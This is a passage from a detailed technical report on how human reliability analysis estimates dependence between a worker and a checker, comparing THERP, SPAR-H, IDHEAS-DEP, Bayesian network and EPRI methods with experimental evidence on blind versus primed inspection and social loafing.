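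| How the analyst uses the 0.10 | Conditional error probability | Joint error probability |
|---|---|---|
| As a conditional probability, without adjustment | 0.10 | 0.0010 |
| As a basic probability, with low dependence | 0.145 | 0.0015 |
| As a basic probability, with moderate dependence | 0.229 | 0.0023 |
| As a basic probability, with high dependence | 0.55 | 0.0055 |

The text of the draft supports using the figure without adjustment. Swain and Guttmann explain the checker's trust in the passage where they derive the figures, and they lower the miss rate from 0.10 to 0.05 when that trust is absent, as with a novice. That would make little sense if 0.10 described a checker with no expectations about the worker. They also say that leaving out a routine check loses a possible tenfold reduction in failures, which is the full effect of multiplying by 0.10. The figure's origin also supports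 this reading, because the Reactor Safety Study used a single factor for the inspection of the valve on the emergency cooling line, and that factor already covered dependence.

The worked examples in Bell and Swain fit this reading. For a mid-month inspection, they take 0.05 from the checker table without adjusting it for dependence. For two operators responding to a coolant leak, they use the dependence equations instead. One operator works at the control panels while the other directs a junior colleague by telephone. Bell and Swain judge that the operator on the telephone will catch about half of the other's errors, so they assign high dependence. They use the first operator's error probability as N for both people. If the first operator has a 0.02 chance of omitting a step, the second has a 0.51 chance of not catching the omission, and the joint probability is 0.0102.

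An analyst who used the 0.10 from the checker table for the same pair would get 0.002, about a fifth of the result from the equations. So an analyst who avoids double counting still has to decide which method suits the case. The checker table seems appropriate when the second person is specifically assigned to check, and the equations when the second person is a colleague who may or may not notice the error.

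The two methods can be compared by solving the equation for the degree of dependence. Suppose the checker, working independently, would have the same error probability as the worker, 0.01. A probability of 0.10 then requires a degree of dependence of about 0.09, which is between the low level (0.05) and the moderate level (0.14). The 0.20 for a check without written materials requires 0.19, somewhat above moderate, and the 0.05 for a special check requires 0.04, just below low. The 0.01 for a hands-on check requires no dependence. The draft therefore gives a hands-on checker full independent credit in this case, although its chapter on dependence calls zero dependence between two people unusual.

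Using 0.10 without adjustment still leaves out some causes of dependence. Factory inspectors expect few defects because defects are rare, and the 0.10 plausibly accounts for this. But it cannot account for a fault that misleads both worker and checker, such as a mistake in the procedure they both follow. Swain and Guttmann estimate that each item in a written procedure has a 0.003 chance of containing an error of commission when it reaches the crew. If the worker follows an incorrect instruction and the checker compares the result with the same page, the check will pass. The joint probability is then about 0.003 + 0.001, or 0.004, four times the figure in the checker table. This is an upper estimate, since an experienced person may notice that the instruction is wrong.

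It is better to add such a cause as a separate term than to raise the 0.10 by assuming a higher level of dependence. With a separate term, the analyst can see that a more careful checker would remove at most a quarter of the risk, and that most of the benefit would come from testing the procedure before the crew uses it.

### Whether the check takes place at all

The checker table applies only to checks that people actually carry out. Swain and Guttmann deal with missing checks under administrative control, by which they mean the checks that a plant requires and how far its staff carry out these and other policies. They put the chance that someone fails to start a required check at 0.001, with a range of 0.0005 to 0.005. Other rules fare worse:

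| Failure | 1980 draft | 1983 edition, as used by Bell and Swain |
|---|---|---|
| Not carrying out a plant policy | 0.01 (0.005 to 0.05) | 0.01 (0.003 to 0.03) |
| Not using a written test procedure | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.1) | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.25) |
| Not using a checklist properly | 0.5 (0.1 to 0.9) | 0.5 (0.1 to 1.0) |

The central values did not change between the editions, but some of the ranges did. Using a checklist properly means doing one step and ticking it off before starting the next, but at several plants Swain and Guttmann saw people do several steps and then tick them all off together. Some reviewers of the draft thought even the 0.5 was too optimistic. For maintenance work, the draft puts the chance that staff ignore an available written procedure at 0.3.

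If a plant omits a fraction q of its checks, and the checker misses a fraction m of the errors in the rest, the overall chance of missing an error is:

q + (1 − q)m

With q = 0.001 and m = 0.10, the probability of missing an error is 0.101, so the omitted checks hardly matter. If staff skip half the checks, it rises to 0.55. The formula has the same form as the dependence equation, with q in place of a, so a checker who skips half the checks misses as many errors as one who does them all under high dependence. A plant that only counted uncaught errors could not tell the two apart. They need different remedies, because supervision can make someone carry out a check but cannot easily stop that person from trusting a colleague.

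Staff can also appear to carry out a check without verifying anything. Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where an inspector had to watch a worker tighten a part with a torque wrench, a tool with a meter that shows the turning force. The inspector was supposed to look up the correct value in his own procedures and read the meter over the worker's shoulder. Instead, he asked the worker for the value. The worker then applied the wrench while looking back at the inspector, not at the meter, until the inspector said it was fine. A plant record would show a completed inspection, and an analyst who gave it the usual credit would underestimate the joint probability by a factor of 10.

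A good system for tracking valves can fail when people are busy. At one plant, an operator called the tagging controller kept a numbered record of every valve that was out of its normal position. After maintenance, he returned the valves to normal and removed their tags. When he was too busy, he sometimes removed the tags first and asked another operator to reset the valves later, so for a time nothing on the valves showed they were in the wrong position. During shutdowns the plant used no tags because there were too many valves, and one person working from a list reset each valve without a second check. Swain and Guttmann say such reliance on one person was typical of nuclear plants.

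An appendix to the draft, a checklist for evaluating written procedures, reports that up to three-quarters of undetected alignment errors arose when staff were returning equipment to service, a stage at which independent physical verification was less likely. The appendix recommends that a second person inspect the position of each item rather than rely on the log entries and tags.

The timing of a check also affects its value. In one exercise, Bell and Swain consider an operator who tests an emergency diesel generator each month and may forget to return it to automatic start. They calculate a 0.009 chance of this error, more than half of it from cases in which the operator uses the written procedure but does not tick off the steps properly. If the error occurs and no one checks, the generator stays unavailable for the full 720 hours until the next test.

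Bell and Swain then add an inspection after 360 hours with a 0.05 chance of missing the error. The average time out of service after an error falls to 360 + 0.05 × 360, or 378 hours, and the generator's overall unavailability falls from 0.009 to about 0.005. The inspection catches 95% of the errors but removes only about half of the expected downtime. Even a perfect inspection could remove only half, because the generator would already have been unavailable for half the month.

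### The SPAR-H rule for extra checkers

SPAR-H, the simplified method descended from THERP, has a different rule for extra checkers. When analysts model a series of checks, they must assign at least moderate dependence to the third error and at least high dependence to the fourth. The worker's error comes first, so these are the second and third checkers' failures. Analysts may assign a lower level if they have a compelling reason and write it down.

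This minimum is less strict than the limit in the THERP draft. Suppose the worker errs with probability 0.01, each checker has a basic error probability of 0.10, and the first checker has zero dependence on the worker. Under the SPAR-H minimum levels, the second checker's conditional error probability is 0.229 and the third's is 0.55. The probability that the worker and all three checkers err is then about 0.00013, compared with 0.0005 under the draft, which leaves out the third checker.

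Whaley and Kelly report that analysts have applied the rule to situations it was not meant to cover. An accident sequence in a plant model may contain several human failure events, and some analysts raised the dependence level of the third or fourth event only because of its position. But a later event in such a sequence is hardly ever a check on an earlier one, and Whaley and Kelly could not think of a case where it would be. The plant models for which SPAR-H was designed do not include second checkers, because checking practices differ from plant to plant.

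The mistake can greatly inflate the calculated risk. If four unrelated events each have a basic probability of 0.01, the rule raises the third to 0.151 and the fourth to 0.505. The calculated probability of the whole sequence is then more than 700 times too high.

Whaley and Kelly limit the rule to cases that meet three conditions:

- The analyst is modelling a second, third or fourth checker as part of the recovery from an error.
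- The checker is standing over the operator's shoulder and checking the work.
- The relationship between the operator and the checker gives a psychological reason for dependence, for example because they know and trust each other and the checker does not use a form.

Whaley and Kelly say the rule is meant to make analysts question how rigorous a plant's checking and paperwork are. Their conditions are hard to reconcile with the THERP draft, which includes over-the-shoulder checking in its routine category and gives it a miss rate of 0.10 when the checker has written materials. Whaley and Kelly consider over-the-shoulder checking a likely source of dependence, particularly when the two people are friends and nothing is written down, as in the torque wrench case.

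## What are the handbook's numbers based on, and what has tested them?

Swain and Guttmann chose the weights of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 by judgement, without counts of how often a second error follows a first. The handbook recommends replacing the weights once data become available, but according to Yang and Park, analysts have used the equations unchanged for over four decades.

Data for estimating a conditional error probability are hard to get because they come only from cases where the first task has failed. By the usual statistical standards, it takes roughly 60 such failures to distinguish a conditional probability of 0.05 (low dependence) from one of 0.14 (moderate dependence). If people fail the first task once in 100 attempts, an experimenter needs about 6,000 attempts to observe 60 failures.

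### An estimate from student operators

Yang and Park used data from the Simplified Human Error Experimental Program, in which Idaho National Laboratory records the errors of 36 student operators and 36 professionals on simplified reactor simulators. They used only the students' results on one simulator, because the professionals rarely made errors on equipment this simple. The students had to raise a reactor's power from 2% to 50% without triggering a shutdown. From the written procedure, Yang and Park selected 11 actions that at least one student got wrong or that could contribute to failure of the whole startup.

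They then solved the general dependence equation for a, the degree of dependence:

a = (c − N)/(1 − N)

Here c is the observed conditional error probability, which is the number of trials with both errors divided by the number with the first error. If c is lower than N, they set a to zero. They used 0.001 for N, the standard SPAR-H value for carrying out an action. They did not estimate N from the experiment, because they assumed that earlier actions had influenced every action in it. With N this small, a is almost the same as c.

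They published results for eight pairs of actions, which the table identifies by their step numbers in the procedure:

| Pair of steps | Trials | Trials with both errors | Failure rate on first step | Conditional error probability | Degree of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 and 8.4 | 15 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 53% |
| 4.1 and 9.2 | 12 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 4.4.1 and 4.4.2 | 16 | 1 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 100% |
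| 5.2 and 6.3.1 | 15 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 53% |
| 6.3.1 and 6.3.2 | 15 | 2 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 6.3.2 and 8.3 | 15 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 8.4 and 8.7.1 | 15 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 8.4 and 9.2 | 12 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 25% |

All eight estimates are above the handbook's 14% for moderate dependence, and five are at or above its 50% for high dependence.

Yang and Park also looked for features that predict the degree of dependence. For each pair, they recorded whether the two actions matched on six features: display area, procedure page, cognitive activity (such as gathering information or carrying out a step), task type, component type and error type. In a regression, these features together accounted for 37% of the variation in the estimates.

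Four features were statistically significant. The estimated degree of dependence was 26 percentage points lower when the actions used different areas of the display, 40 points lower when the task types differed and 22 points lower when the error types differed. But it was 28 points higher when the cognitive activities differed. Yang and Park suggest that these pairs of actions may be successive phases of one job, such as a diagnosis and the action that follows from it. The result for display areas agrees with the handbook's advice that closeness in space raises dependence.

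The regression equation fits some of the published pairs badly. It predicts 99% for steps 4.1 and 8.4, where the counts give 53%, and 68% for steps 8.4 and 8.7.1, where they give 20%.

### How much the student data can show

For six of the eight estimates, both actions failed in only one trial. Only one student failed step 4.4.1, and that student also failed step 4.4.2, which gives the estimate of 100%. Five students failed step 8.4, and one of them also failed step 8.7.1. The 95% confidence interval for one in five runs from about 0.5% to 72%, which covers low, moderate and high dependence. Yang and Park conclude from the spread of their estimates that no single level can represent the dependence between human actions. But with counts this small, the estimates would vary widely even if every pair had the same true degree of dependence.

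The choice of pairs also raises the published figures, because the table includes only pairs with at least one joint failure. No more than about five students failed any given first step, so a pair's estimate is zero with no joint failures and at least 20% with one. Estimates of 5% or 14%, the handbook's two lower weights, were impossible, so the results cannot show that those weights are too small.

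Yang and Park do not state how many pairs went into the regression, but the published p-values imply about 45. Many of these pairs must share steps and students, so they are not independent, and the p-values probably overstate the significance of the results.

For some pairs of steps, the result depends heavily on the assumed basic error probability, N. The calculation uses an N of 0.001, yet a third of the students failed step 8.4. With N at one third, the degree of dependence between steps 4.1 and 8.4 falls from 53% to 30%. Even the 30% could be due to chance, because a failure rate of 0.25 on step 4.1 corresponds to only four of 16 students. If each of the four had an independent one-in-three chance of failing step 8.4, at least two would fail it 41% of the time. The right N is probably somewhat lower than one third, since the observed rate may include the effects of earlier errors, as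 Yang and Park assume, but it is unlikely to be as low as 0.001 for a student.

Differences in ability could also produce these results. A weak student will fail several steps even if no error leads to another. This counts as dependence in THERP because the student's ability affects both tasks, but that effect would not carry over to a check by a second person with different abilities. All the pairs in the study are successive actions by one operator, and some are several sections of the procedure apart. The formula would work just as well on counts from workers and their checkers, but the study's percentages should not be applied to them. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary and are adding more data.

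### Small steps and whole events

Analysts also disagree about where to apply the weights. THERP presumes dependence, but Whaley and Kelly want analysts to have a "compelling reason" before assuming any between whole human failure events.

Whaley and Kelly base their argument on research into how people make sense of events. People start with a picture of the situation and fit new information into it. If the information does not fit, they either explain it away or change the picture. An operator with a wrong picture will therefore keep taking wrong actions until something forces a rethink, such as an alarm, a colleague's different view or a sign that the approach is not working. Working memory holds only about four items at a time and relies on cues, so even an interruption can dislodge a mistaken idea. Whaley and Kelly say a restroom break might do so. But they do not think a long delay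 or a new crew guarantees independence, because a whole organisation can share a mistaken belief.

They illustrate this with an incident at a shut-down reactor. An electrical disturbance opened a relief valve, which stuck. Operators stopped the leak within 17 minutes, after the plant had lost about 2,000 gallons of cooling water. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then assessed how close the event had come to core damage. In the most likely path to damage, the operators first fail to recognise the leak and then fail to start injecting water within 70 minutes.

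Whaley and Kelly assign zero dependence between these two failures. They judge that the crew would recognise the leak because the cooling pumps would begin to malfunction and set off alarms as the water level fell. High dependence would have put the probability of the second failure above 0.5, whatever its basic value.

Whaley and Kelly's conclusion depends on the crew believing the alarms after disbelieving the falling level indicator, yet they list disbelief of indications as a cause of dependence. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also gives reason for caution. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) cites it as a case in which operators had many hours to respond and still made mistakes. An analyst who claims independence should therefore show that a new cue would appear and explain why it would change the crew's minds.

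Much industry practice starts from the opposite assumption. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes traditional methods that treat all the human failure events in a combination as dependent unless the analyst justifies otherwise. These methods can leave tens of thousands of combinations to evaluate, and the results are often overcautious. Whaley and Kelly's default seems better suited to investigating a real incident, where the analyst can find out why the first error happened. They acknowledge that this information is seldom available for a general plant model, and they present their advice as points to consider, not official rules.

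### Methods that look for a cause

With SPAR-H's general dependence table, the analyst judges whether two events involve the same crew, happen close together in time, take place in the same location and come with additional cues. The answers point to one of the five THERP levels, and the analyst uses the equation for that level. This makes the choice of level more systematic but keeps THERP's untested weights. Whaley and Kelly say the table was designed to find situations in which a mistaken understanding is likely to persist, and they allow analysts who document their reasons to override it.

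The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-DEP, replaces the five levels with an analysis of how the first failure changes the conditions for the second. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) divides this analysis into three steps.

The analyst first checks for complete dependence, which applies if both actions use the same procedure, a problem with that procedure probably caused the first failure, and the crew has no opportunity to recover in between. Otherwise, the analyst checks whether the two actions share a function or system, a time period, personnel, a location or a procedure. If they share none of these, the analyst treats them as independent.

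The second step is a quick calculation. For each relationship that applies, the analyst decides what the first failure would change and assigns an impact value, d. The formula is:

conditional error probability = 1 − (1 − N)(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)...

Suppose the same crew performs both actions, and the first failure leaves them with a wrong picture of the situation (0.3). It also makes them likely to misread a shared procedure (0.05) and leaves them with between one and two times the time they need (0.1). If N is 0.01, the conditional error probability is 1 − 0.99 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.41.

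With only one impact value, the formula becomes d + (1 − d)N, which is the THERP equation with d in place of a. If the first failure biases the crew towards a wrong strategy, d is 0.05, and the result is the same as under THERP's low dependence. But many impact values are much smaller than 0.05, the lowest THERP weight above zero. If the outcome of the first failure distracts the crew, d is 0.002, and the second action can reduce the joint probability by a factor of up to 500, compared with up to 20 under low dependence. The impact values come from the NRC's method for estimating individual error probabilities, not from counts of paired failures.

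In the third step, the analyst drops the impact values, adds the changed conditions to the description of the second action, and recalculates that action's error probability from the start.

An analyst can also remove an influence by giving a reason why it would not operate. One accepted reason is that an adviser from outside the crew would review the crew's actions and could question its interpretation. In the quick calculation, this can reduce an impact value from 0.3 to zero, which assumes that the adviser would not also be misled. Kichline and colleagues do guard against missing information by requiring an analyst who cannot choose between the low, medium and high values to use the high one.

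### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents the common influences directly, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a level of dependence. It is a diagram of variables and the probabilistic links between them, in which evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others. In the invented example of calm and rushed shifts, the probability that a shift is rushed starts at 0.5. A worker's error raises it to 0.9, because most errors happen on rushed shifts. The checker's expected miss rate then rises from 0.10 to 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.164.

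*Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) distinguishes a failure that reveals an existing problem from one that creates a new problem. An operator's failure while following a procedure is evidence that the procedure was already poor. But a failure can also leave the crew with more stress and less time, which changes the conditions for the next action.

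Cheng and colleagues work through a power failure in which operators have to open steam valves by hand. In their network, two shared factors, stress and team effectiveness, link a communication error to a later error in which the operators work on the wrong component. When they assume that the communication succeeds, poor conditions become less likely, and they report that the probability of the later error falls by about 2%, from 0.000457 to 0.000447.

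The reported fall in the probability of poor team effectiveness after a successful communication, from 0.438 to 0.430, is too large because of a calculation error. Bayes' rule requires dividing by the probability of successful communication, which is about 0.987 from the reported figures, but the calculation divides by 1. The correct probability after a success is 0.436.

Cheng and colleagues do not calculate the effect of a failed communication, which is the important case for a joint error probability. Their published figures imply that a failure would raise the probability of high stress from 0.33 to 0.79 and the probability of poor team effectiveness from 0.44 to 0.60. These two changes alone could make the later error at most 2.75 times as likely, raising its probability to about 0.0013. Low dependence in THERP would give 0.05, about 40 times as much.

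This gap shows how much the result depends on the causes an analyst includes. Ordinary stress makes errors only somewhat more likely, so one error is weak evidence that another will follow. To reach the THERP figures, the network would need a cause that makes both errors very likely when it is present, such as a wrong instruction that both people follow. The calculation also leaves out any new stress that the failure itself creates, so the gap does not show which figure is right.

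### Modelling the shared cause as a separate event

In 2025, EPRI, the US electric power industry's research institute, completed a method that adds the shared cause to the plant model as a separate event. Thornsbury and colleagues group human actions that could all fail for the same reason, describe that reason in a short narrative and estimate its probability. The model treats an action as failed if either its own failure event or the shared event occurs. Engineers already model common causes of equipment failure in much the same way.

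In an example from Thornsbury and colleagues, operators have seven ways to protect the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps. The chance that operators fail to recognise the need for an action ranges from 0.00014 to 0.027. If the seven failures were independent, the chance of all of them occurring would be about 3 in a billion billion. The researchers instead estimate a probability of 0.0005 that the crew concentrates on the wrong problem and neglects the seals. As a cross-check, they take the lowest of the seven individual probabilities, 0.00014.

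This method avoids a problem with chains of conditional probabilities, in which extra actions keep reducing the result, as in the example of the technician who had learned the wrong procedure. But the 0.0005 is a judgement. Thornsbury and colleagues start from an earlier EPRI value of 0.00001 and multiply it by 5 for uncertainty and by 10 because the crew has less than an hour to recover. In April 2026, reviewers found no fundamental flaws in the method but asked for more documentation of its technical basis.

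### Minimum values for joint error probabilities

The argument for a minimum joint error probability, usually 0.00001, is that it covers causes nobody has modelled. If three independent failures each have a probability of 0.001, their joint probability is 1 in a billion, and nobody knows enough about human behaviour to justify a figure that low. The minimum raises it by a factor of 10,000.

The case against a uniform minimum is that it causes double counting and hides the benefit of extra recovery actions, as Presley and colleagues described. The EPRI method avoids the double counting by adding one event for all the causes that the analyst has not identified and linking it to almost every human action after the start of an accident. Different combinations of failures then share this event, so the model counts it once. The event's probability is still a judgement, and extra recovery actions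 still cannot reduce the total below it.

A minimum of this size has no effect on an ordinary check. In the opening example, the joint probability for the worker and checker is a hundred times the minimum even when independence is assumed, so the minimum would not reveal overlooked dependence.

### The NRC's instructions of December 2025

The current NRC handbook applies to staff who assess incidents and inspection findings. It largely adopts Whaley and Kelly's position on whole human failure events. Analysts have to identify a mistaken understanding that could persist from one event to the next, and they may not assume dependence simply because two events appear in the same accident sequence. They also have to look for anything that could correct that understanding, such as new cues or different people. The NRC adds that a ten-minute gap may make no difference, while a change of shift may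 matter a great deal.

The handbook gives analysts several ways to account for dependence:

- They can adjust the performance shaping factors of each event, for example when poor training affects both.
- They can use the SPAR-H table with the THERP levels. If they depart from the table, they have to document their reasons, and a human reliability expert should validate a departure that could affect a significant regulatory decision.
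- They can use IDHEAS-DEP. The quick calculation works with error probabilities from any method, but the detailed analysis requires probabilities from the NRC's own method.
- They can apply a minimum joint probability of 0.00001.

The NRC consulted the people who first recommended minimum values. It reports that their main purpose was to make analysts consider dependence, as Presley and colleagues had suspected. A lower value is therefore acceptable if there is a good basis for little or no dependence. When staff assess the safety significance of an inspection finding, they should first consult a human reliability expert about whether the cues differ, whether there is a shift change between the actions, whether an earlier success would have corrected the crew's thinking, how much time is available and how the work is divided. They must then record the justification.

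NRC staff may now use IDHEAS-DEP in regulatory assessments, so Yang and Park's 2026 statement that the alternatives to THERP had remained largely at the research stage understates its status. The staff may also still use the THERP levels with their original weights.

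## Why does a checker miss what the first person missed?

A checker can miss the same error as the first person for two reasons. The checker may defer, by expecting the work to be right, accepting an answer already on the page, relying on the other person to be careful, or yielding to someone of higher rank. Or the error may be hard to see, so that two people working independently would both be likely to miss it. A blind check, in which the checker does not see the first answer, prevents much of the deference but does not make hard-to-see errors easier to find.

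### Errors that are hard for everyone

Suppose 90% of errors are easy and each person misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each person misses half. The two people work separately and never see each other's results. Out of 1,000 errors:

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the work | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Missed by the first person | 9 | 50 | 59 |
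| Missed by both | 0.09 | 25 | 25.09 |

Each person misses 5.9% of the errors. If the misses were independent, both people would miss 0.35%, but they actually both miss 2.5%, about seven times as many. The first person has found nearly all the easy errors, so 85% of the remaining errors are hard. The second person misses 43% of all the remaining errors. Solving the THERP equation for the degree of dependence gives about 0.39, which is between moderate (0.14) and high (0.5), although neither person has deferred to the other.

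A third person would miss half of the errors that got past the first two. Harris and Chaney's inspectors may have found fewer defects in later rounds for the same reason.

The general rule needs only the average miss rate, μ, and the variance of the miss rate from one error to another, σ². For two equally good people who work separately:

P(both miss) = μ² + σ²

a = σ² / (μ(1 − μ))

In the example, μ² is 0.0035 and σ² is 0.0216, so most of the joint misses come from the variation in difficulty. The two people miss errors independently only if σ² is zero, meaning every error is equally hard to find.

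This idea comes from software engineering. Engineers sometimes guard against programming faults by running several versions of a program together, each written by a separate team, in the hope that no two will fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled how versions fail together. A later paper, *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, identifies their key idea as recognising that some inputs are more difficult than others. Teams that never communicate can still mishandle the same difficult input.

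John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 programmers, who each wrote a version of the same program. They ran every version through a million automated tests. According to Jack Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*, many versions failed in exactly the same way on the same input. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption for the problem they had set, with many caveats about other problems.

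*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods, and showed that using different methods makes joint failures less likely. Suppose two checkers use different methods, and the 10% of errors that are hard for one are all easy for the other. Each checker still misses 5.9% of errors, but both miss only 0.11%, less than a third of the figure for independent checks. This is negative dependence, and it does not require rivalry between the checkers.

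Littlewood and Miller also found an exact symmetry between the choice of input and the choice of program. Applied to checking, this means that two people's results on the same error are dependent because errors vary in difficulty, and one person's results on two errors are dependent because people vary in ability. The second kind of dependence may have occurred with the weaker students in Yang and Park's simulator data.

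Making each person more reliable does not always make the pair much more reliable. *The Effect of Testing* examines a similar trade-off in software, where debugging improves each version but may make the versions more alike. In the example, training both people to find every easy error would lower each person's miss rate from 5.9% to 5%, but they would still both miss 2.5% of errors, and the degree of dependence would rise to 0.47. Training that halved the miss rate on hard errors would cut the share of errors both people miss to about 0.6%.

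A mistake in a procedure that both people follow is one kind of hard error. Swain and Guttmann describe a highly skilled operator in a simulated loss-of-coolant accident who spent several minutes running back and forth along a control panel looking for a switch, because the procedure gave the wrong four-digit number for it. At Three Mile Island, the emergency procedure did not tell operators what to do if the high-pressure injection system had started automatically.

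Whaley and Kelly's reasons for expecting dependence include several that make errors hard for everyone to find, such as misleading feedback, masked symptoms and an event that resembles a familiar one. Any of these could mislead a second crew that had never spoken to the first.

Deference adds to the effect of shared difficulty. Suppose the second person in the example accepts the work without looking in 20% of cases and checks it properly in the rest. The chance of missing an error that the first person missed rises from 43% to 54%, and the degree of dependence rises from 0.39 to 0.51. A blind check would only lower the dependence to 0.39, so an analyst who measured 0.51 would be wrong to attribute all of it to deference.

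### Less effort in a shared task

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. For example, people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when they are in a group. One explanation is that people make an effort only to the extent that they expect it to affect the result. People can easily justify doing less when there is a second check, because one careful person could often do the whole job.

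*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) tested this with 36 participants in a simulated chemical plant. Each person ordered chemicals, changed coolant and monitored an automated process. To verify the automation's diagnosis, they had to open two readings. Some participants did all three tasks alone. Others shared the monitoring with an unseen partner at the next workstation and knew that the experimenters would evaluate only the team's result.

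Over 144 trials, people working alone made an average of 112 full checks, while those with a partner made 85. The number rose slightly over time for people working alone and fell slightly for people in pairs. At least one member of the pair made a full check in 125 trials. This was not significantly more than the 112 for people working alone, although a study of this size could easily miss a real advantage.

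The averages suggest that adding a second person helped less than it could have because both partners checked less often than someone working alone. Two people checking independently at the solo rate would have left about 7 trials unchecked, but the pairs left 19. At the pairs' lower rate of checking, two independent people would have left about 25, so the partners did not tend to skip the same trials. An analyst who used the solo error rate for each member of the pair would therefore underestimate the probability that both fail, even if their lapses were independent.

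The automation never failed in this experiment, so the figures measure effort, not missed faults. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) covers both. People who shared the task and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the pairs did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as well as people working alone, and the pairs did better than one person. This suggests the loss depends largely on whether anyone can tell who did the work.

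Earlier experiments had found the same drop in individual effort. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) and a 2007 study by Domeinski and colleagues, people who believed they had a partner made fewer checks and were more likely to overlook a failure. But participants working alone checked almost everything, which left little room for a pair to do better, so these experiments could not show whether adding a second person was worthwhile.

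### Blind and primed inspection

In the monitoring experiments, two people worked at the same time, but a check usually comes after the work, and the checker may or may not see the first result. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) compared checkers who saw the first result with checkers who did not, in a search for rare targets.

Participants looked for the letter E in 320 simulated mammograms that also contained similar-looking Fs. Only 10% contained an E. Each image stayed blurred except where the participant moved the mouse, so Cymek could record how much of it people examined and for how long. A coloured frame put them under slight time pressure. Some people worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team. The computers were not actually connected, and Cymek formed the pairs afterwards by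 combining people's results.

The first experiment used blind inspection and had 60 participants in the final analysis. Cymek expected social loafing from both inspectors but found none. The groups examined about the same share of each image and took about the same time. People working alone found 40% of the targets, first inspectors found 50% and second inspectors 46%, and these differences were not statistically significant. The two inspectors in a pair together found 71%.

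Cymek observes that the pairs did slightly better than two independent people would have done at the rate of those working alone, which was about 64%. But the inspectors in the pairs each found more than the people working alone did. If they had checked independently at their own rates, the pairs would have found 73%, slightly more than they did. This gives a degree of dependence of about 0.07, close to THERP's low level.

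The partners could not influence each other, so any real dependence must have come from hard targets or shared conditions, such as fatigue late in the session. With only 19 pairs, the apparent dependence could also be due to chance. The targets were all the same letter in the same kind of visual noise, so they probably varied less in difficulty than errors in a hospital or power plant.

In the second experiment, with 57 other participants, the second inspectors made a primed check. They saw marks that Cymek had scripted but that they believed their partner had made. For the first three-quarters of the session, the marks identified every target correctly. In the last quarter, there were no marks, although the images contained nine targets.

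| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Share of image examined | 89% | 91% | 87% |
| False alarms in the whole session | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Targets found in the last quarter, out of 9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. They raised fewer false alarms than either group. Cymek suggests they had become more reluctant to mark anything the first inspector had left unmarked. First inspectors may have worked harder than people working alone because they knew a partner would see their marks, although the difference in time between these two groups just missed statistical significance.

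The last quarter comes close to a direct test of deference, because the scripted partner missed easy and hard targets alike. Second inspectors missed 66% of those targets, compared with 64% for people working alone, which gives a degree of dependence of 0.05. But each group had only 19 people, and the published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 15 percentage points fewer misses for second inspectors to 18 more. The upper end would be high dependence, so the experiment does not show that deference was harmless. Second inspectors also examined slightly more of the images in the last quarter, so the sudden absence of marks may have alerted some of them.

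Cymek and Manzey got a clearer result in an earlier pair of experiments, published in 2022, in which participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. With blind checks, neither person reduced their effort. With primed checks and a highly reliable first inspector, the second person checked much less and found fewer defects, and did not spend the time saved on the other tasks. Even so, the pairs found more defects than people working alone.

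Cymek suggests that a heavier workload may have strengthened the effect in the earlier study. If so, studies of second inspectors with nothing else to do are a poor guide to how nurses or control-room operators check a colleague's work between other duties. But the two studies also differed in other ways. In the chemical task, the first person's alert applied to the whole product, while in the image task, the first person's mark showed exactly where to look.

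All the partners in Cymek's experiments had equal standing, so the experiments can't show whether rank affects checking. The evidence that checkers yield to authority comes mainly from interviews with hospital staff.

### Compensating for a weak partner

People do not always do less when someone else has the same task. Social psychologists have found that an audience can improve performance on a simple, well-practised task, and that people may compete when others can see what each person contributes. People may also work harder to make up for a weak partner (social compensation), which Domeinski and colleagues observed in automation monitoring.

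Two other studies that Cymek reviews suggest that the second person adjusts their checking to how well the first appears to have worked. Conte and Jacobs asked people to check a document that someone else had already reviewed. When the first reviewer was highly reliable, the second spent less time and missed more errors. This did not happen when the first reviewer was less reliable.

Marija Bertović studied people who searched ultrasonic images of a copper component for cracks and other flaws. Some second inspectors heard that their partner was highly experienced, while others heard only that they had a partner. The two groups found about the same number of flaws. In both groups, the first inspector had found 66% of the flaws, and seeing their partner's mistakes apparently influenced the second inspectors more than the partner's reputation did.

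This pattern supports Swain and Guttmann's decision to give a checker more credit when the worker is a novice. It also suggests that dependence may be strongest when the first person is very good. A plant worker who errs once in 100 tasks is much more like the reliable partner in these experiments than the partner who missed a third of the flaws. The studies in which people kept up their effort alongside a mediocre partner are therefore weak evidence that checkers in such a plant would do the same.

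### Rare errors

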